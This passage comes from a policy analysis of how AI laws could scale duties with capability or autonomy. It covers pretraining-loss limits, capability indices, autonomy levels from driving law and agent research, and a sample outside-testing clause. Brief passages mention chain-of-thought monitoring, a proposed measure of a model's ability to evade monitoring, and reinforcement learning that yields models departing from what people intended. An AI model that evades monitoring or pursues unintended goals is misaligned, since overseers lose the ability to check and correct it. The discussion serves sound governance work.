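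*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal for common limits. The limits would be based on perplexity "and other measurements". Developers could go past the first limit after reaching a milestone such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the current practice of checking a model by reading the reasoning it writes out. Pachocki hopes further limits would follow.

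That would be a set of tiers, as the term is used here. If the first limit were 0.70, a developer with a model at 0.701 could continue, but one with a model at 0.699 would have to wait until researchers reached the milestone.

Developers may reach such thresholds quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the 13 models for which OpenAI had published losses, all measured on the same held-out data from OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier pace and less than five months at the later one.

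Some writers doubt that the break is a lasting change of pace. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so the gains from two years of ordinary research and unused computing power arrived at once. If so, the steep line is partly a catch-up and should flatten. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact of measurement, since newer models train on more code and OpenAI tested them on code. thezvi doubts this explanation but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out data set is small. Ivanov's results are some evidence against Ord's explanation, because the findings were similar whether open models were measured on code, web text or a mixture of other data.

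### Objections to a limit on loss

Developers cut text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's model splits a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90 per token, and another's splits it into 300 tokens with an average of 0.75. The total loss is 225 for both, so the models predict the passage equally well, but the second appears far ahead. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Dividing total loss by the number of characters corrects for this and gives both models 0.225. OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment would not be hard, and Ivanov made a similar one when comparing open models.

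A model's loss also depends on the text used to test it. As oaoage explains, only the slopes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves can be compared, because each company measured its models on its own code. An agency could solve this by keeping one secret collection of recent text and running every developer's model on it.

Loss also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows where the floor is. Suppose a developer lowers its loss from 0.9 to 0.8. If the floor is 0.5, the developer has removed a quarter of the avoidable error. If it is 0.7, the developer has removed half. A formula that charged the same amount for each 0.01 reduction in loss would treat both cases as equal progress.

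A developer can also make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model can be extremely capable, but its loss is infinite if the test text contains a Z, because it gives Z a probability of zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An auditor would notice that trick immediately. Subtler ones might include an unusual way of cutting text into tokens, or training for some goal other than predicting the next token, and for these it may be unclear whether the developer is cheating. The paper proposes that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out anything the developer had hidden.

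A more basic objection, already visible in the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5.2, is that loss misses later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, singles out GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The oaoage report gives these figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the index:

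| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The same mismatch between loss and score appears on a smaller scale in three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, which had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

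Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The estimate came from a model that predicted index scores from loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If closed models behave the same way, a strict cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. The true effect might be smaller, because companies under a cap would put more effort into reinforcement learning than the companies in the sample did.

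### Kaplan's counter-proposal and the AI Futures Project

Kaplan objects to loss as a limit partly because it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning and is easy to shift. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan also objects that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A company that stayed under a loss limit by relying more on such environments might end up with a more dangerous model.

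Kaplan would keep loss, a model's average error on text, but track three other measures with it: the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are much closer than loss to what worries people about advanced AI, and Kaplan's list covers every stage of training. Anthropic also plans to share data on such measures with OpenAI and others.

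The measure of research speed would be hard to use in a statute. METR had unusually good access when it assessed research speed for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it. A regulator could demand to see the evidence in confidence, but it would still lack a settled method for turning it into a number a court could review.

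Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, considered a simple version of Pachocki's idea in which companies would not train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They expect this limit to do some good, but less than other ways of slowing development. They worry most that researchers would keep finding better training methods without using them, so that a company that broke the limit, or a rival that stole the methods, could advance very quickly. They also find it plausible that further training could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

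They still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies could amend the standard once they had a first version. They worry little about the difficulty of comparing laboratories, since they think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared data set.

Their view of comparability seems right, and a legislature is better placed than a group of companies to act on it. An agency can require companies to use the same test text, and it can measure loss per character and inspect the training code. None of these steps would make loss reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, so a law that used loss alone would still miss a large part of what models can do.

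### How the measures compare

| Requirement | Capability index | Time horizon | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable unit** | Fair. Two models fix the scale, but others move when it is refitted | Fair. An hour is an hour, but the longest tasks rely on estimates | Fair. Steady on a fixed text, with an unknown floor |
| **Comparable between developers** | Good, if one body runs it | Good, if one body runs it | Poor now, good with a shared text and a count per character |
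| **Available before the duty falls due** | Fair before release, poor during training | Fair before release, poor during training | Good |
| **Outside verification** | Good | Fair. Needs unpublished tasks and paid experts | Poor without access to the pretrained model |
| **Known relation to harm** | Poor to fair | Fair for long projects, unclear for others | Poor |

The index's greatest strength is that outsiders can rerun its public tests on any model they have access to. Loss is harder to check because it has to be measured on the model as it was before later training, and companies with closed models rarely let outsiders use that version. Ivanov could calculate loss only because the 19 models were open, and had to leave out one that was too big for the available machine.

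The index is therefore the best single basis for a sliding scale, even though its units are imperfect. It reflects gains from every stage of training, and people can at least inspect its errors. The time horizon may suit duties that depend on how long a system can work alone. Loss is more useful as an early warning because it is available while there is still time to prepare. An agency could use a model's loss to decide when testing must begin and its index score to decide how much testing the developer must do.

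### General scores and tests of specific dangers

All of these measure general capability. Tests for specific dangers measure something narrower, such as how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen or whether it can break into a well-defended network. Two models can both score 160 on an index when one is strong in biology and the other in coding. A duty scaled to the index would be the same for both, even though only the first may be any help with a pathogen.

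Some developers already base important decisions on the narrower tests. They publish safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities in advance and set out how test results will be used in decisions about developing or releasing a model, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). A statute that used the same kind of test would be closer to existing practice than one built on an index, and it would not discourage useful abilities.

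Results of this kind can be measured on a continuous scale. Suppose that 5 of 50 novices complete a simulated sequence of steps without a model, and 10 of another 50 complete it with one. The success rate is 10 percentage points higher with the model, and a formula could in principle charge for each point. But a difference of five people could easily be chance, and distinguishing a 10-point increase from a 12-point one would require thousands of participants. For now, such trials are better at showing whether a model gives substantial help than at measuring how much it gives. They may also take months, whereas an agency can run a benchmark overnight.

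Specific tests also cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. Pachocki argues for a general measure on these grounds, writing of the next transformative capabilities that "we may not be testing for them today". General measures are not much better for predicting which dangers will appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development whom thezvi quotes, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which level of loss. A high general score can give an agency reason to examine a model more closely, but the agency can't use it to predict what it will find.

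If a law combines testing requirements that rise with capability and a separate threshold for each dangerous ability, as suggested earlier, the general score can determine how much testing a model needs, and tests of specific abilities can be used to set the thresholds. A model at 170 on the index might need three times as many hours of outside testing as one at 150, whatever its strengths. If the tests showed that either model gave novices substantial help with a pathogen, the controls for biological risk would apply to that model in full.

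This arrangement works poorly when a model passes the hardest test available for some danger, because the test can no longer show how far the model's ability exceeds that level. The post on upper bounds suggests measuring models on problems that no one has solved, which cannot run out in the same way. But these problems are awkward to use as legal tests, because nobody knows beforehand how hard they are. Until better tests exist, the safer rule is to presume that a model that passes the hardest test for a danger has the dangerous ability, unless its developer shows otherwise.

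## Writing autonomy into a legal duty

A model has the same capability score whether it works in a laboratory or in a bank. Its *autonomy*, meaning how far it acts without a person directing or approving its steps, depends on what the bank lets it do. It might only suggest payments for a clerk to check, or it might send them by itself. A statute that refers to a model's autonomy therefore refers to something that isn't settled until somebody deploys the model with particular tools, permissions and supervision.

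Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, call autonomy a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. An *agent* is a system that uses an AI model to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision, while one that can browse the web, write documents and run code has low autonomy if it has to consult its user before each step. In *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), the same AI system can have different levels of autonomy for different tasks within one workplace, depending on how much authority it has for each task.

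Most scales of autonomy also only rank systems, without measuring how much more autonomous one is than another. Suppose a law charged $1 million per level on a five-level scale, so that level 4 cost twice as much as level 2. Renumbering the levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would keep them in the same order and describe the systems just as well, but the fourth level would now cost four times as much as the second. Other positive numbers in the same order could make that ratio anything above 1, so a ranking can't provide the ratios that a sliding scale needs.

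Tiered rules require only a ranking of autonomy levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, calls for stricter controls at each higher level of autonomy without quantifying the difference between levels.

### Six levels of driving automation

Lawmakers have already tried to turn levels of autonomy into legal duties for cars. SAE International, an association of engineers, first published its levels of driving automation in 2014. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), describes them roughly as follows.

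| SAE level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly, ready to step in |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | May look away, but takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and can reach a safe stop alone | Need not respond, and may be only a passenger |
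| 5 | Drives itself wherever a competent person could | Is a passenger |

The biggest change for the person in the driving seat comes between Levels 2 and 3, when they may stop watching the road. The step from Level 1 to Level 2 changes much less, although both steps are one level. The levels also don't measure how hard the driving is. A shuttle that drives itself around one car park can be at Level 4, while a car that steers itself across a continent while its driver watches the road is at Level 2.

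An inspector can't confirm a level just by testing the car. In their 2022 joint report for the British government, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission quote SAE's own standard, which says that no complete set of tests can verify a feature's level and that the level expresses what the designers intended. The border between Levels 3 and 4 is particularly blurred. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", but that can mean simply stopping in its lane, which some Level 3 cars can also do in limited conditions.

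### Levels in German and Californian law

Germany added automated driving to its Road Traffic Act in 2017 and 2021. The 2017 provisions, on "highly or fully automated" driving, cover only Level 3, according to the research service. The 2021 provisions allow Level 4, but only in operating areas that the authorities have approved. The two levels carry different kinds of duties. At Level 3, whoever switches the feature on is still legally the driver, as the reinsurer Gen Re explained when the 2017 provisions passed. Drivers may look away, but must take over when the car signals them to or when "obvious circumstances" show that the conditions for using the feature no longer hold. At Level 4, the law places duties on the vehicle's keeper and on a new role called technical supervision.

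The level numbers have caused some confusion. The drafters of the 2017 provisions relied on a German scale that ran from 0 to 4, and Gen Re reported that the law covered levels 3 and 4. On SAE's scale, the same provisions cover only Level 3. In January 2026 the German government proposed replacing "highly or fully automated" with "automated". The category may include few new cars anyway, because Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced early in 2026 that they would stop offering Level 3, citing high costs and low demand.

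California uses SAE's levels to decide which vehicles its rules cover. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, defines an autonomous vehicle as one that can operate at Level 3, 4 or 5, or that its makers designed to do so. The department may use any relevant information to decide whether a vehicle qualifies, including manufacturer demonstrations and media reports. This is sensible because there is no conclusive test, but it relies on the department's judgment rather than a measurement. A company can't avoid the rules by having a person sit in a test vehicle and monitor it, because the vehicle still meets the definition.

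The definition refers to the April 2021 edition of SAE's standard. An earlier version of the definition, in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, included the words "as may be revised", which seemed to let SAE, a private association, change what the law covered.

California counts Levels 3, 4 and 5 all as autonomous, and the amount of testing it requires depends on other things, including weight. Manufacturers have to test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to put vehicles into public use. Each phase takes 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. A goods vehicle counts as heavy-duty from 10,001 pounds, so one extra pound can multiply the required mileage by ten with no change in autonomy.

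### The British self-driving test

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses a "self-driving test" instead of levels. A vehicle passes if its makers intend a feature to let it travel autonomously, and the feature can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The result depends on place and circumstances, so a car may pass on motorways and fail in towns. The test did not come into force when the Act became law.

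For each self-driving feature, the government's authorisation must state where the feature may operate, how to switch it on and off, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the driving seat who can take over. One car might have a motorway feature that needs a user-in-charge and a parking feature that doesn't. The legal category therefore applies to a feature in a particular place, not to the whole car.

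The Act largely follows the Law Commissions' report. The Commissions accepted that driving technology forms a continuum, and that a very good driver-assistance feature may look much like a self-driving one. They still wanted a line, because the law has to settle who is responsible. Under the earlier test for drafters, watching the road is a duty that doesn't come in amounts, because the person in the driving seat either has to do it or doesn't. Once the law allows them to look away, it would be unfair to punish them for missing a cyclist. Under the report's scheme, nobody can prosecute the user-in-charge for the way the car drives while the feature is on. The company that put the car forward answers to a regulator instead, and an insurer compensates victims without proof of fault.

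Research on attention also supported a binary threshold. People find it harder to monitor a task passively than to do it themselves, so many drivers would fail to meet a duty to stay half-alert. The Law Commissions criticised the German rule on obvious circumstances because someone who isn't concentrating may well miss a road sign. They also worried that companies could use such duties to blame users for failures of the technology.

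The hardest moment under this scheme is when the car hands control back to the person. A car may issue a "transition demand", a signal to take over within a set period, and the user becomes responsible when the period ends. The Law Commissions didn't recommend a length, because the time people need varies with the traffic, the time of day and what they were doing. A United Nations regulation on lane-keeping systems sets a minimum of 10 seconds, which some consultation respondents thought far too short. So even this binary rule includes a continuous quantity, the length of the transition period, that a regulator could adjust.

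After a crash, police and insurers also need to know who was responsible at the time. The Act requires authorisations to make it possible to tell which feature, if any, is engaged "at any given moment". The UN regulation requires cars to record the date and time whenever the lane-keeping system switches on or off or prompts the driver to take over. A level assigned at the factory would not show who was responsible, because a person drives a Level 3 car much of the time.

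### Autonomy in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, quote the Act's explanation that such systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". A system with a little independence fits this description, as does one with a great deal. Autonomy is also among the Annex XIII criteria for systemic risk, and the Act provides no scale in either place. Article 14 comes closer to a graded duty, since it requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be proportionate to their risks, level of autonomy and context of use. But it contains no formula, so how much oversight is enough remains a matter of judgment.

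Annex XIII, unlike Article 14, treats autonomy as a property of the model. The European Commission could test how long a model can work usefully without help, but that is a capability, much like the time horizon. No test of the model could show how much freedom thousands of businesses will give it.

### Grading AI agents

Researchers have proposed many scales for AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts these scales by whether they grade the agent's performance, the agent's role beside the user, or the user's own role. If a statute relies on such a scale, it is important that an inspector who repeats an assessment would reach the same grade.

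Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who shares the planning and can take over any part of the job. At level 3 the agent leads and the user is a *consultant*, whom it asks for advice. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs consent for something consequential. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can only read the logs and switch the agent off.

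Feng and colleagues illustrate their five levels of autonomy with one agent, whose model and tools stay the same throughout. At every level, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI. At level 1 the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research, and at level 5 it writes the whole report. They propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical design and its environment. Giving the agent a new tool could invalidate the certificate.

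To find the level, a tester would first run the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it reached a required success rate, T, it would be at level 5. If not, the tester would let a standby user give approvals, then advice, and then more help until the agent reached T. But the result depends on the tasks and on T. An agent that completes 85 percent of the tasks alone is at level 5 if T is 80 percent, but at a lower level if T is 90 percent. An incompetent agent would get the same low level as one whose developer had deliberately restrained it. An inspector could reproduce the result only with the same tasks, the same T and a standby user who behaved similarly.

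Cihon and colleagues assessed ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, by reading their code instead of running it. They rated each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes, including what actions the agents can take and how they involve people. Some ratings come directly from a setting, such as the one that lets a developer choose whether an agent asks for human input always, only when it is about to finish, or never. Seven of the ten applications received the highest autonomy rating for human involvement.

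Three researchers rated each application. Their agreement was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for the actions available to an agent, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The lower score arose partly because developers add tools of their own. It is too low for a legal duty, since two inspectors could easily disagree about what the same agent can do. They would agree more often about a setting, but its name can mislead. Even an agent set to "always" ask may carry on after a delay if its developer has supplied an automatic reply. A person may also supervise one agent in an application while several others work for that agent unsupervised. Code inspection is cheap and safe because nobody has to run the agent. It seems best suited to checking that a required control exists before anyone relies on that control.

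Measurements of agents in use show how much freedom people give them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks also contributed.

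A product can become more autonomous simply because its customers get used to it. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

Anthropic also had Claude rate the autonomy of nearly a million individual actions by its customers' agents from 1 to 10. Anthropic treats these ratings as comparisons between actions rather than precise measurements, so a fee per point would have the same problem as a fee per level. Outsiders can't repeat the ratings without the data, and Anthropic often can't tell whether a customer's staff check an agent's work later.

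The length of a turn is easier to reproduce. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, calculates it from usage records that Claude Code produces. It counts everything between two human inputs as one turn, whereas Anthropic stops timing when the agent stops, so a statute would have to specify how to measure a turn. An inspector with the records could then get the same number as the company, which neither of the other methods can guarantee for an overall grade.

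### One coding agent under three settings

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to repair its billing software. The job takes 120 actions of 30 seconds each, an hour in total. Five of the actions are irreversible, such as emailing customers or deleting records that have no backup. The company can have an employee approve every action, approve only the actions on a list, or watch without approving any. The list covers four of the five irreversible actions because whoever wrote it forgot one.

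| | Approve everything | Approve listed actions | Approve nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User's role (Feng and colleagues)** | Operator, level 1 | Approver, level 4 | Observer, level 5 |
| **Human involvement (Cihon and colleagues)** | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
| **Longest working time between approvals** | 30 seconds | 25 minutes | No approvals in 60 minutes |
| **Most actions in a row without approval** | 0 | 50 | 120 |
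| **Irreversible actions approved by a person** | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The model, its training compute and its capability score are the same in every column. A fee proportional to the level would quadruple when the company went from approving every action to approving only listed actions, then rise by a quarter when it stopped approving any. But the first change removes human approval for one irreversible action, while the second removes it for the other four.

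The last three rows contain times, counts and shares, which a formula can multiply. Each measures only part of what people mean by autonomy, and each has its own weakness. Time between approvals depends on how fast the machine runs. Anthropic offers a mode that makes one of its models produce output 2.5 times as fast, which could shrink the 25-minute stretch to 10 minutes for the same work. Counting actions avoids this problem, but an action that changes one line of code counts the same as one that wipes a disk.

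Of these measures, the share of irreversible actions that a person approved is the most closely related to harm. A statute should use it together with the number left unapproved, since a company that approves 99 percent of 100,000 irreversible actions still leaves 1,000 to the agent. The statute would also need to define "irreversible". Anthropic counts sending an email to a customer as irreversible, while deleting a file might count only if there is no backup.

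Approval is a useful check only if the person thinks about what they are approving. Someone who faces 120 requests in an hour may stop reading them, and would still get a perfect score in the table. Anthropic argues that laws shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its data show that experienced users approve less and interrupt more, but not that they catch more mistakes this way, and the company has a commercial interest in whether laws require such approval. Even so, a rule limited to irreversible actions would avoid most of the friction, since only 0.8 percent of actions in Anthropic's sample appeared to be irreversible.

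Legislators also have to decide whose duties depend on these numbers. A developer can't know on the day of release which setting each customer will choose, and the default is a poor guide. Claude Code, for example, asks for approval of each action by default, but many experienced users change that setting. The developer's duties could depend on the most permissive setting it offers, which an inspector can check in advance. The duties of the company that uses the agent could depend on its own records, which would have to include the permission setting, every approval and the time of each, much as a car has to record when its lane-keeping system was on. Otherwise, if an agent deleted a customer's data, nobody could establish whether a person had approved it.

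## Deciding which duties can be graded and drafting the formula

A duty can scale with a measure of capability or autonomy only if it can be required in different amounts. A quick check is whether half of the duty would be worth anything. Half a registration is useless, but five days of outside testing will usually find some of the problems that ten days would.

Bommasani and colleagues list disclosure, third-party assessment and incident reporting as separate interventions that a threshold might trigger. A drafter can likewise separate the duties in a bill and check whether each one can be graded.

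| Duty | Does it come in amounts? | What a formula could set |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Yes | Days of testers' work |
| Audits | Yes | Audits per year |
| Fees and fines | Yes | Dollars |
| Insurance | Yes | The sum insured |
| Reporting deadlines | Yes | Hours or days |
| Security measures | Partly | Hours spent looking for weaknesses |
| Incident reports | Partly | The deadline and the amount of detail |
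| Release permit | No | The evidence an applicant must bring |
| Registration | No | Nothing |
| Ban | No | Nothing |

Even when a duty comes in amounts, equal steps in a formula can add unequal burdens. Suppose a law shortens the time between audits by one month for each extra point on an index. Going from 12 months to 11 adds about a tenth of an audit a year, while going from 4 months to 3 adds a whole one. A drafter who wants the burden to rise evenly should write the formula in audits per year. Reporting deadlines have a similar problem. A company may need staff on call all weekend if its deadline drops from two days to one, but it will hardly notice a drop from 15 days to 14.

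Required insurance can rise smoothly with a model's score only while insurers will sell it. If a formula requires $5 billion of cover and nobody offers more than $1 billion, the duty becomes a ban on release. Fines are easy to scale, but because they punish a breach, they are better based on the seriousness of the breach or the company's revenue than on the model's score.

Only some security duties can be graded. Basic measures, such as encrypting the files that contain a model, should apply in full to every developer the law covers, because a thief needs only one gap to get in. Testing for gaps can be graded, and a law could require more hours of attempted break-ins by hired specialists as a model's score rises.

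The duty to report an incident has to be yes or no, since an agency can't investigate an accident it never heard about. The deadline and the paperwork can vary, but they should depend on the incident, because a serious accident calls for a fast report even if the model involved is weak.

A release permit, like the licence in the MONITOR Act, is a yes-or-no decision whatever the formula. The agency could still ask for 20 days of test results from one applicant and 100 from another with a more capable model. The testing required would then increase with capability, but an applicant that narrowly failed would still be refused.

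### A clause for outside testing

Outside testing is probably the easiest of these duties to put into a formula. The following clause is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

> (1) Before releasing a covered model, a developer shall obtain D days of independent testing, where D = 10 + 5 × (S − 140).
>
> (2) D is at least 10 and at most 120. The agency shall round D to the nearest whole day.
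>
> (3) S is the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The agency shall calculate S within 30 days of receiving the model, using the version of the index in Schedule 1.
>
> (4) Until the agency issues a score, D is 120. If the agency misses its deadline, the developer may use its own estimate of S.
>
> (5) A day means eight hours of work by one qualified tester.

A model that scores 140 needs 10 days of testing. Each additional point adds five days, up to a maximum of 120 days for scores of 162 and above, so a model that scores 150 needs 60 days.

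The clause has to name a version of the index because scores change when Epoch AI revises it. Gemini 3 Flash scored 152.88 in an early table and 150.71 in a later one, which would shorten the testing period from 74 days to 64. In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced its statistical method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, justifies the change on the grounds that the new method estimates uncertainty better. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average, or five days of testing.

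The schedule should also state which set of tests counts and how much thinking time the model gets for each answer. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, a gap that would make a 30-day difference if no cap applied. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set 150 as the score of GPT-5 at its "medium" thinking setting, but the early table gives 150 to GPT-5 at "high". A statute that mentioned only GPT-5 would leave it open to dispute which setting was meant.

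A new version of an index may also leave older models without a score. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, switched indexes in November 2026 because the latest version of its previous index had re-scored only the newest models. A law can avoid this gap by keeping a model's old score in force until the agency issues a new one.

The agency can measure capability itself, because Epoch AI publishes the code for the index, which draws on 41 benchmarks. Doing so would avoid complaints about conflicts of interest, since Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models appear on the index, funded the paper behind the method. Epoch AI owns the index, so the government would want an agreement that covers its use and upkeep.

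The date of measurement matters because developers often keep improving a model until they release it. Under this clause, the agency scores the version that the developer submits. If further training then raises the score from 150 to 153, the developer can simply add 15 days of testing.

Without a floor, the formula would require minus 48 days of testing for GPT-4o, which scored about 128 when it came out. The agency also has to round the number of days, not the score. If it rounded the score to a whole number first, a model at 149.5 would need five more days of testing than one at 149.4. If it rounds the days, the required testing changes by one day for every fifth of a point.

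Every new model starts without a score, so the default will apply often. The default is 120 days, which gives developers a reason to cooperate with the measurement, whereas a 10-day default would give them a reason to put it off. But 120 days would also punish developers for the agency's delays, so the clause lets them use their own estimate after 30 days.

The definition of a day may be the most important line in the clause. If a day meant a calendar day, the maximum would delay a leading model's release by about four months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. A closed model could therefore be released just as open ones caught up with it. Counting testers' working days avoids this, since ten testers can do 120 days of work in 12 days. But an idle day would still count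 in full, so the law should also list what the testers have to cover.

### Whether the cap already applies

The cap already applies to every leading model. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, set a record of 174 on the index, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Without the cap, it would owe 180 days. The previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169 and would owe 155. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, and Lee puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, the score at which the formula reaches the cap. All five models owe 120 days, even though the best scores 12 points higher than the weakest. The same 12-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol doubles the duty from 60 days to 120.

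At the frontier, then, the sliding scale has become a flat duty. It makes fine distinctions only between weaker models, where they matter least.

Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, the best models pass through the range from 140 to 162 in 19 months. Removing the cap would keep the formula working, but the testing required of the leading model would rise by 70 days each year.

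A flatter slope would last longer. If the duty rose from 10 days at 140 to 120 days at 200, each point would add about 1.8 days, and the duty for Claude Fable 5.2 would be 72 days. The duty for GPT-5 would be 28 days instead of 60. On the same trend, the leading model would still reach the new cap in less than two years. Any fixed numbers will need revising soon, so they belong in a schedule that an agency can change.

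### The same policy as a threshold and as tiers

A drafter could write this policy as a threshold of 150, with 60 days of testing for models that reach it and none for the rest. A three-tier version could require 10 days from 140, 60 days from 150 and 120 days from 162. Applying each version to four real models gives these results.

| Model | Score | Threshold | Three tiers | Sliding scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
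| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.45 | 0 days | 10 days | 12 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.93 | 0 days | 10 days | 60 days |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 60 days | 120 days | 120 days |

The last score comes from a newer version of the index than the others, but it is so far above the cap that a small shift would not matter.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are 0.07 points apart, much less than the index can reliably distinguish. The threshold requires 60 days of testing for GPT-5 and none for Claude Opus 4.5. The tiers reduce this gap to 50 days, and the sliding scale requires the same testing for both. The threshold also requires no more testing for Claude Fable 5.2 than for GPT-5. Raising the requirement at 150 points from 60 days to 120 would match what the sliding scale requires for Claude Fable 5.2, but it would also apply to GPT-5 and double the gap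 between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The tiers look lenient because each uses the value at the bottom of its range. A drafter could instead use the middle values, which are 35 days between 140 and 150 and 90 days between 150 and 162. The requirement for any model in those ranges would then be within 30 days of the sliding scale, but the requirement for a model that just reached 140 would be 35 days instead of 10.

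Tiers with middle values come fairly close to the slope, and they need less precise scores except near the steps. For a frontier model today, the tiers and the slope produce the same result. The case for the slope therefore depends on someone keeping its range up to date.

### A low entry line with a slope above it

Many laws with formulas set a low, clear threshold for entry and impose duties that increase above it. Training compute could set that threshold, which is consistent with its role in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. For example, the testing clause could cover every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

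This approach keeps most of the certainty of a threshold, and a developer that stays well below the threshold never needs a score. A covered developer cannot know its exact duty until it has a score, but it can plan for between 10 and 120 days.

The cliff at the entry line is only 10 days of testing if models just above the line have low scores. At an invented price of $20,000 per day, that would be $200,000, or less than 2 percent of what a 10²⁵ FLOP training run cost in 2024. But a developer with efficient methods might reach a score of 160 with slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP and owe nothing, while the same score with slightly more compute would require 110 days. Almost the full cliff therefore returns for the developers that get the most capability from their compute.

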